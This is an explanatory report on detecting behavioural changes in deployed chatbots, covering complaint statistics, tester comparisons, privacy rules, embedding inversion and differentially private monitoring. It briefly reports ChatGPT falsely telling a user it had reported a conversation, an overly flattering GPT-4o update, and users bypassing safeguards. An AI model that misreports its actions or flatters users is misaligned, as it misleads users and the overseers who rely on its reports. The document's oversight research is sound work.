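A company can monitor complaints like any other series. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day and normally draws 20 complaints. If a fault spoils 1% of the conversations and one in 20 affected customers complains, the daily total rises to 25. A CUSUM set to give one false alarm per 1,000 days needs about 12 days to detect that rise, assuming complaints arrive independently. One day would be enough if the fault doubled the complaints.

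An automatic check that could recognise the spoiled conversations would find 100 of them on the first day. Most of the delay is because 95 affected customers don't report the problem.

Complaints don't arrive independently, because people read each other's posts. One popular screenshot can prompt hundreds of people to complain about something that has been happening for months. Changes in the business also affect the number of support requests. SpaceXSI (2026), the company that now makes Grok, reports that its support tickets rose by 175% after it merged its support team with that of the coding tool Cursor and took on a wider range of products. A monitor tracking total tickets would have raised an alarm even if no model had changed. The company should instead track complaints per active user for each product and sort them by subject.

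SpaceXSI has its own AI agent, Grok Bot, handle many of these tickets, and estimates that it would otherwise have hired 200 more people. Software can read every complaint and group similar ones within minutes, which might have helped Brooks. Using the same model to serve customers and sort their complaints is risky, because an update that makes it worse at one job may make it worse at the other. For example, a model that has become too agreeable might reassure an upset customer and close the ticket.

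Some complaints that users make to a chatbot never reach the company. Brooks believed ChatGPT when it claimed to have reported the conversation, and Adler mentions another distressed user who thought his messages were reaching OpenAI's executives. A provider could count the messages in which users ask the chatbot to report something to the company. This count would be available immediately and would include people who never find the support form.

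### What expert testers notice

Expert testers are somewhere between reviewers and users. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried out each new version in what it called a "vibe check". Before the launch, its members correctly judged that HH was too inclined to prolong conversations and give praise, and they discussed this in a dedicated Slack channel.

This success doesn't show how reliable testers' impressions are. Nobody has published how often the team objected to versions that turned out to be harmless, and a tester who objects to every change will eventually object to a harmful one. OpenAI has promised to give testers' impressions more weight, which makes their false-alarm rate more important.

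A blind comparison would test the impression that a new version of a model is more flattering. Suppose ten testers each read 20 pairs of answers to the same requests, one from the old version and one from the new, without knowing which is which. If they pick the new version as more flattering in 120 of the 200 pairs, chance would produce a result at least that lopsided about 0.6% of the time, provided that their choices are independent. The test takes an afternoon and needs no live traffic, but the testers must first have noticed the flattery to know to compare it.

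### No direct trial

No published study seems to have exposed reviewers, users and an automatic monitor to the same behavioural shift and recorded when each detected it. The studies of attention used pointers and baggage scans, the moderation study used single videos, and the cases from OpenAI and xAI include no record of what a monitor would have shown at the time, so this evidence doesn't support a ranking of the three.

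Researchers could make a fair comparison using stored conversations. They could replace some answers after a randomly chosen point with answers from an altered model, then give the monitor the full stream and the reviewers a random sample. They would also need unaltered streams to measure false alarms. Users are the hardest group to include, because their reactions are realistic only if a faulty model answers their own questions. Paid volunteers who know they are in a study would probably look for faults more carefully than ordinary users.

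### Machines select and people interpret

In the systems that OpenAI describes, software selects conversations and people interpret them. This can greatly increase the number of affected answers that reviewers see. If 0.1% of answers are affected, and a classifier catches half of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 5% of the flagged answers are affected. The 20 reviewers would then see about 57 affected answers an hour instead of 1.2, and could expect to see five within about five minutes. They should also miss a smaller share of the affected answers they read, because such answers are less rare among those flagged.

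The classifier's developers have to know roughly what it should detect, so the company should also have some reviewers read randomly chosen answers. If four of the 20 reviewers do this, they will still come across an affected answer about every four hours, including the kinds that the classifier can't detect.

A person can also notice a problem first and then have it measured, as when an OpenAI researcher noticed the goblins and colleagues counted them. Suppose a pharmacy reviewer sees one reply that clearly belongs to a different customer. The reviewer writes a question for an AI judge, such as whether a reply addresses the customer's request, and runs it on 10,000 stored answers from before the latest release and 10,000 from after it. If an accurate judge finds no misplaced replies in the first set and ten in the second, a difference that extreme would occur by chance in about one in 500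 such comparisons. The engineers then know that the fault is real, roughly how common it is and which release to examine, and they can add the question to the automatic checks.

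## What privacy rules allow a monitor to see

A company can check past answers for something new only if it has kept them and is allowed to analyse them. For much of the traffic, at least one of these conditions isn't met.

### Gaps in a provider's records

When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days unless the company has a legal or security reason to keep it, according to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). Anthropic also removes deleted chats from its storage within 30 days. A monitor that counts words as answers go out will already have counted these conversations, but an engineer who looks for examples two months later won't find them.

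Logs of business traffic have larger gaps. OpenAI normally deletes API requests and answers from its logs after 30 days. Under *Zero Data Retention*, which requires OpenAI's approval, it never logs them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) confirms that this option also covers its most advanced models. Anthropic, by contrast, requires business customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

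Some analyses also depend on users' permission. Sheahan's AI judges read only conversations from ChatGPT users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Anthropic required existing Claude users to make a similar choice by October 8, 2025. Anthropic may keep the chats of users who agree for up to five years in de-identified form.

Finally, a company may hold conversations that its engineers can't open. After the faults of August 2025, Anthropic wrote that its privacy controls limited how and when engineers could look at users' conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. In a passage Willison quotes, it says this "prevents engineers from examining the problematic interactions needed to identify or reproduce bugs". The limits slowed the diagnosis, but they need not have delayed detection, because software could have counted misrouted requests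 or stray Thai characters without showing anyone a conversation.

Outsiders see even less. When Anthropic shared results from its Insights trial, it removed descriptions of how users had bypassed its safeguards, so an outside group checking whether those safeguards had weakened would have missed some of the most useful evidence.

Short retention periods make slow changes especially hard to detect, because those changes show up only against an old baseline. Keeping weekly refusal rates after deleting the text solves this, as long as the counting method stays the same.

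### Shifts among users who opt out

Suppose a chatbot refuses 2% of requests, and 20% of its traffic comes from users who don't allow the company to analyse their conversations. An update then raises the refusal rate by 5 percentage points for these users, perhaps because they ask more medical and legal questions, and by 0.5 points for everyone else. The overall rise is

0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 percentage points,

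but the monitor measures only 0.5. At one false alarm per billion answers, it needs about 35,000 answers to detect this, compared with 5,000 if it could sample all traffic. A large service would produce either number quickly. The greater danger is that staff see a rise of half a point and decide it can wait, when the users they can't observe have a problem ten times as large. If the shift affected only those users, the monitor would never detect it.

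Changes in who opts out can also cause false alarms. Suppose a new pop-up leads 40% of users to withdraw permission. If the chatbot had refused 6% of their requests and 2% of everyone else's, the measured refusal rate falls from 3.6% to 2%, even though the model hasn't changed. The company could avoid this by recalculating the baseline from the users who remain.

No provider seems to have published how conversations differ between users who opt out and those who don't, so the size of this bias is unknown. Sheahan's finding that violations were about twice as common when a user's mood worsened may not hold for users who opt out.

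### What European law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to conversations that relate to an identifiable person. Two of its principles matter most for monitoring:

- **Purpose limitation.** A company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not reuse it in ways that are incompatible with them. The GDPR treats statistical analysis as compatible if the company applies suitable safeguards, which favours monitors that produce only totals.
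- **Data minimisation.** A company may process only the data it needs for its purpose. If the pharmacy can detect a rise in refusals from a daily count, it will struggle to justify storing every conversation for that purpose.

Neither principle forbids reading conversations, and somebody has to read the answers to find out why the assistant gives the wrong dose. But questions about medicines reveal health information, which the GDPR protects more strictly, so the pharmacy would need a stronger legal basis than an online bookshop would.

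The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires some records to be kept. Under *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and major modifications, and support monitoring after the system is on the market. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule that providers must keep these logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The appliedAI Institute explains that companies using the systems have a similar six-month duty.

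These logging duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of July 8, 2026 postponed them until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as software that ranks job applicants, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system.

Providers of high-risk systems also need a plan for *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and analysing data on how a system performs in use. According to the law firm Steptoe, the 2026 changes kept this duty, and the European Commission must publish guidance with a template by September 2, 2027. The amended Act, as given in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones the logging rules but doesn't mention the chapter on post-market monitoring, so that chapter has formally applied since August 2,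 2026. It probably has little effect for now, because the EU also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

It is unclear how much text the logs must contain. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, and for other systems it refers to "events". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, mentions only one finished technical standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are insufficient, because many serious failures arise from how people delegate work to a system and supervise it. Logging more about delegation and supervision would also mean recording more about the people involved.

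Data protection law makes it difficult to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, to monitor a model for bias. The 2026 amendment extends a legal basis for processing such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could use this basis. A company could now rely on it to check whether an update has made a chatbot less helpful to members of one religion.

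### A court order that preserved deleted chats

A US federal court order in May 2025 temporarily required OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. The order came in a copyright case over the use of New York Times articles to train language models. It covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and standard API traffic, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with Zero Data Retention, whose content OpenAI had never stored.

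The order didn't give monitors any more data. OpenAI put the logs in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations. The preserved data runs from April to September 2025, so it may well include deleted chats from when the flattering GPT-4o update was live. OpenAI's researchers can't use those chats to study what went wrong with the update.

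The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI must still keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also preserve new logs from accounts connected with websites the publishers listed.

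The dispute over the logs continued in July 2026, when the publishers asked a judge to penalise OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT conversations (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question in early November.

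### Text, embeddings, labels or counts

A company that wants to store less can replace the conversations with something derived from them:

| What the company keeps | What it can still check later | What a leak could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Any question, including new ones | Everything the user wrote |
| Embeddings | Broad changes in meaning or subject | Much of a short text |
| Labels for each conversation | Only what the labels describe | Sensitive facts, such as a label for self-harm |
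| Daily counts | Only changes in what the company counted | Little, unless a count is very small |

The increased use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's output shows what a company loses by storing less data. When a researcher suggested checking the word, OpenAI could calculate how much its use had risen since the launch of GPT-5.1. A company that had kept only the counts for a short list of words would have had no earlier figure for "goblin". Daily counts of 100,000 words would have included that figure without requiring the company to store any text, but they couldn't have shown in how many conversations the user had mentioned goblins first.

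Software can often turn embeddings back into text, even though people can't read them. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University published a method that guesses the text, computes the guess's embedding, and uses a trained model to compare it with the stolen embedding and revise the guess. It repeats these steps until the two embeddings are close. The method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly and could extract patients' names from embeddings of clinical notes. It recovered longer texts exactly much less often, and the attacker must be able to run the same embedding model. The pharmacy customer's question about ibuprofen is about ten tokens long, so a company should protect the question's embedding as carefully as the question itself.

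Storing average embeddings is much safer than storing individual ones. A detector based on mean distance needs only the mean embedding of each cluster, so the company can delete the individual embeddings after adding them up. Classifiers need the individual embeddings, but Morris and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to embeddings made it much harder to recover the exact text while barely affecting searches.

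Noise of this kind hardly affects a monitor that averages many answers. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of an embedding's 768 components moves a single embedding by about 0.28, but it moves the mean of 10,000 embeddings by only 0.003, which is less than the 0.01 that the mean varies by without the noise.

### Adding noise to counts

Even a count can reveal what one person discussed. If a report lists three conversations about a rare disease in a small town, and the next version that omits one known user's data lists two, anyone who sees both versions learns that the user discussed the disease.

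*Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise to the results. Let D be a set of conversations and D′ the same set without one person's data. A procedure M satisfies the definition if, for every possible set of results S,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S),

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The parameter ε (epsilon) is the *privacy budget*. At ε = 1, any result is at most 2.7 times as likely with a person's data as without it, so the result reveals little about whether that person is in the data.

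For a count, the usual method is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical distribution with a sharp peak at zero. If one person can change the count by at most s, the noise has a standard deviation of

√2 × s / ε.

At ε = 1, that is about 1.4 if each user adds at most one mention of a word, and about 28 if each may add 20. The noise doesn't depend on the size of the service. This is how it would affect a count of "goblin" if the word's rate rose from 1 to 2.75 per 10,000 answers:

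| Answers counted | Mentions before | Mentions after | Ordinary random variation before | Noise, one mention per user | Noise, 20 mentions per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.75 | 1 | 1.4 | 28 |
| 1 million | 100 | 275 | 10 | 1.4 | 28 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 27,500 | 100 | 1.4 | 28 |

With a million answers, the rise of 175 mentions is clear even with the larger noise, but with 10,000 it would be hard to detect even if no noise were added. The earlier remedy for repeated answers, counting each user at most once a day, also keeps the noise small.

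Counting many words requires more noise. If one user's answers can contain 500 different words on the list, that user can change 500 counts at once, and the noise on each count grows to about 700. This would hide the rise of 175, though a rise of 17,500 at the largest service would still be obvious. *Gaussian noise*, which follows a normal distribution, would reduce the 700 to around 100, but the guarantee would then allow a tiny probability δ, here one in a million, that a result reveals more than ε permits.

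### Why rare topics vanish

When the company chooses the words in advance, noise is enough. If software discovers topics in the conversations, the name of a topic can itself reveal that somebody discussed it. The software therefore publishes a topic only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, a Google project, use the threshold

τ = 1 + σ × z,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. With σ = 10 and δ = one in a million, z is 4.75 and the threshold is about 49. A topic that occurs in 1,000 conversations will pass. One that occurs in ten has a chance of about 1 in 17,000.

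New faults often start out as rare topics. If a fault produces ten strange conversations an hour, it probably won't appear in a private summary of the day's traffic for about five hours. Examining several characteristics lengthens the delay, because SHIP divides its privacy budget among them. With five characteristics and three levels of detail, the budget has to cover 15 steps, and the threshold rises from 49 to about 200.

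### Checking again uses up the budget

Every new result reveals a little more, and under the simplest accounting the values of ε add up. If a service publishes a count with ε = 1 every day, the total for a daily user reaches 30 after a month. The guarantee then allows a result to be ten trillion times as likely with that person's data as without it, which is practically no protection.

To keep the total budget at 1 over 30 days, the company can give each daily count 1/30, which raises the standard deviation of the Laplace noise from 1.4 to 42. With hourly counts, it would be about 1,000. At 100 million answers a day, the goblin's rise is about 730 extra mentions an hour, which wouldn't show in a single hourly count but would be clear in the first full day's count. Gaussian noise grows only with the square root of the number of releases, so its standard deviation would be about 110 on each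 hourly count, and the rise would be visible within an hour.

A monitor can save much more of its privacy budget by announcing only its alarms, not the counts. A standard algorithm called AboveThreshold adds noise to the threshold and to each count, and reports only whether the noisy count is above the noisy threshold. It uses up its budget only when it raises an alarm, however many checks came before, which suits a monitor because most of its checks should find nothing. At ε = 1, the noise on each hourly count would have a standard deviation of about 6 if each user added at most one mention an hour.

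Differential privacy protects people from those who see the results. The software still has to read the conversations, so adding noise to the results doesn't by itself make collecting the conversations lawful or consistent with a promise not to keep them.

### Private summaries from Google

Clio doesn't provide a mathematical guarantee of privacy. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at Google that does. It finds cluster centres with a differentially private version of k-means, adds noise to the cluster sizes and drops small clusters. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to each cluster's keyword counts and gives the most frequent keywords to a language model, which writes a summary without seeing the conversations.

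Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared its topics with those from a simplified, non-private version of Clio. The total ε here adds up the budgets for the separate steps:

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Match with the non-private topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 0.907 |
| Very low | 17 | 0.723 |
| Low | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium | 8 | 0.271 |
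| High | 5 | 0.078 |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the "very low" setting to 300 at the "high" one. Even the "high" setting has a total ε of 5, which protects privacy far less than ε = 1. Between the first two private settings, Urania lost only 11% of its clusters but 36% of its topic match. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which, so an operator would not know which faults the summaries would miss.

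AI judges preferred Urania's summaries to the non-private ones in 62 to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because Urania's were more concise. This is weak evidence of quality, because both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the judges rated them separately. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), Google nevertheless applied Urania to people's requests for AI-generated images, which its staff can access only under strict limits.

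SHIP starts from the questions that analysts want to answer. A language model identifies which characteristics matter, such as the subject or the type of request, and sorts each conversation into nested categories. SHIP then publishes an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real data. At ε = 1, another model given only this table answered 63% of factual questions about the WildChat conversations correctly, compared with 6% for a model given only Urania's summaries.

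The comparison favours SHIP because Google built it for this task. Privacy noise explains little of the gap, since Urania still reached only 7% and SHIP 59% with the privacy budget relaxed to ε = 10. Urania's main handicap was probably that its summaries lack the statistics needed to answer the questions.

SHIP did badly when the researchers used it to study the order in which users moved between topics. Nearly all long sequences are rare, so the table contained too many short ones. A monitor based on that table could miss faults that appear only after several changes of topic.

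Neither project tested whether its summaries would reveal a change in a model. Liu and colleagues list handling a continuous stream as an open problem, along with protecting all of a user's conversations instead of just one. To compare one week with another, an operator could use part of the privacy budget to find the cluster centres once, keep them fixed, and then publish only noisy counts for each cluster.

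### Monitoring without users' conversations

Probe prompts avoid most of these limits because the company writes the questions itself. It can keep the answers for years, show them to any engineer and rescore them with a new judge. Probes can also test the servers that handle zero-retention traffic. However, they cover only the situations that somebody thought of. Sheahan argues that some failures appear only under the full range of real use, as with the spreadsheet macro that deleted a user's rows.

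A provider could also check live traffic before discarding it. OpenAI is testing Private Safety Processing for customers with Zero Data Retention. OpenAI's existing checks for these customers examine each interaction separately. The new system looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrowly defined signal. The same approach could produce a count of refusals or stray characters if the customers' contracts allow it, though OpenAI hasn't announced such a use.

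Otherwise, only the customer can monitor its own live traffic. The pharmacy can store its assistant's answers, subject to its own legal duties, even if the model provider keeps nothing. But at 10,000 answers a day, it would take about 20 days to detect the rise in "goblin". If 1,000 customers of that size sent noisy counts to a shared monitor, together they would have enough answers in about half an hour, so daily reports would be enough to detect the rise on the first day. At ε = 1, the combined noise from 1,000 separate reports would have a standard deviation of about 45 mentions, while the rise would add 1,750 mentions a day.
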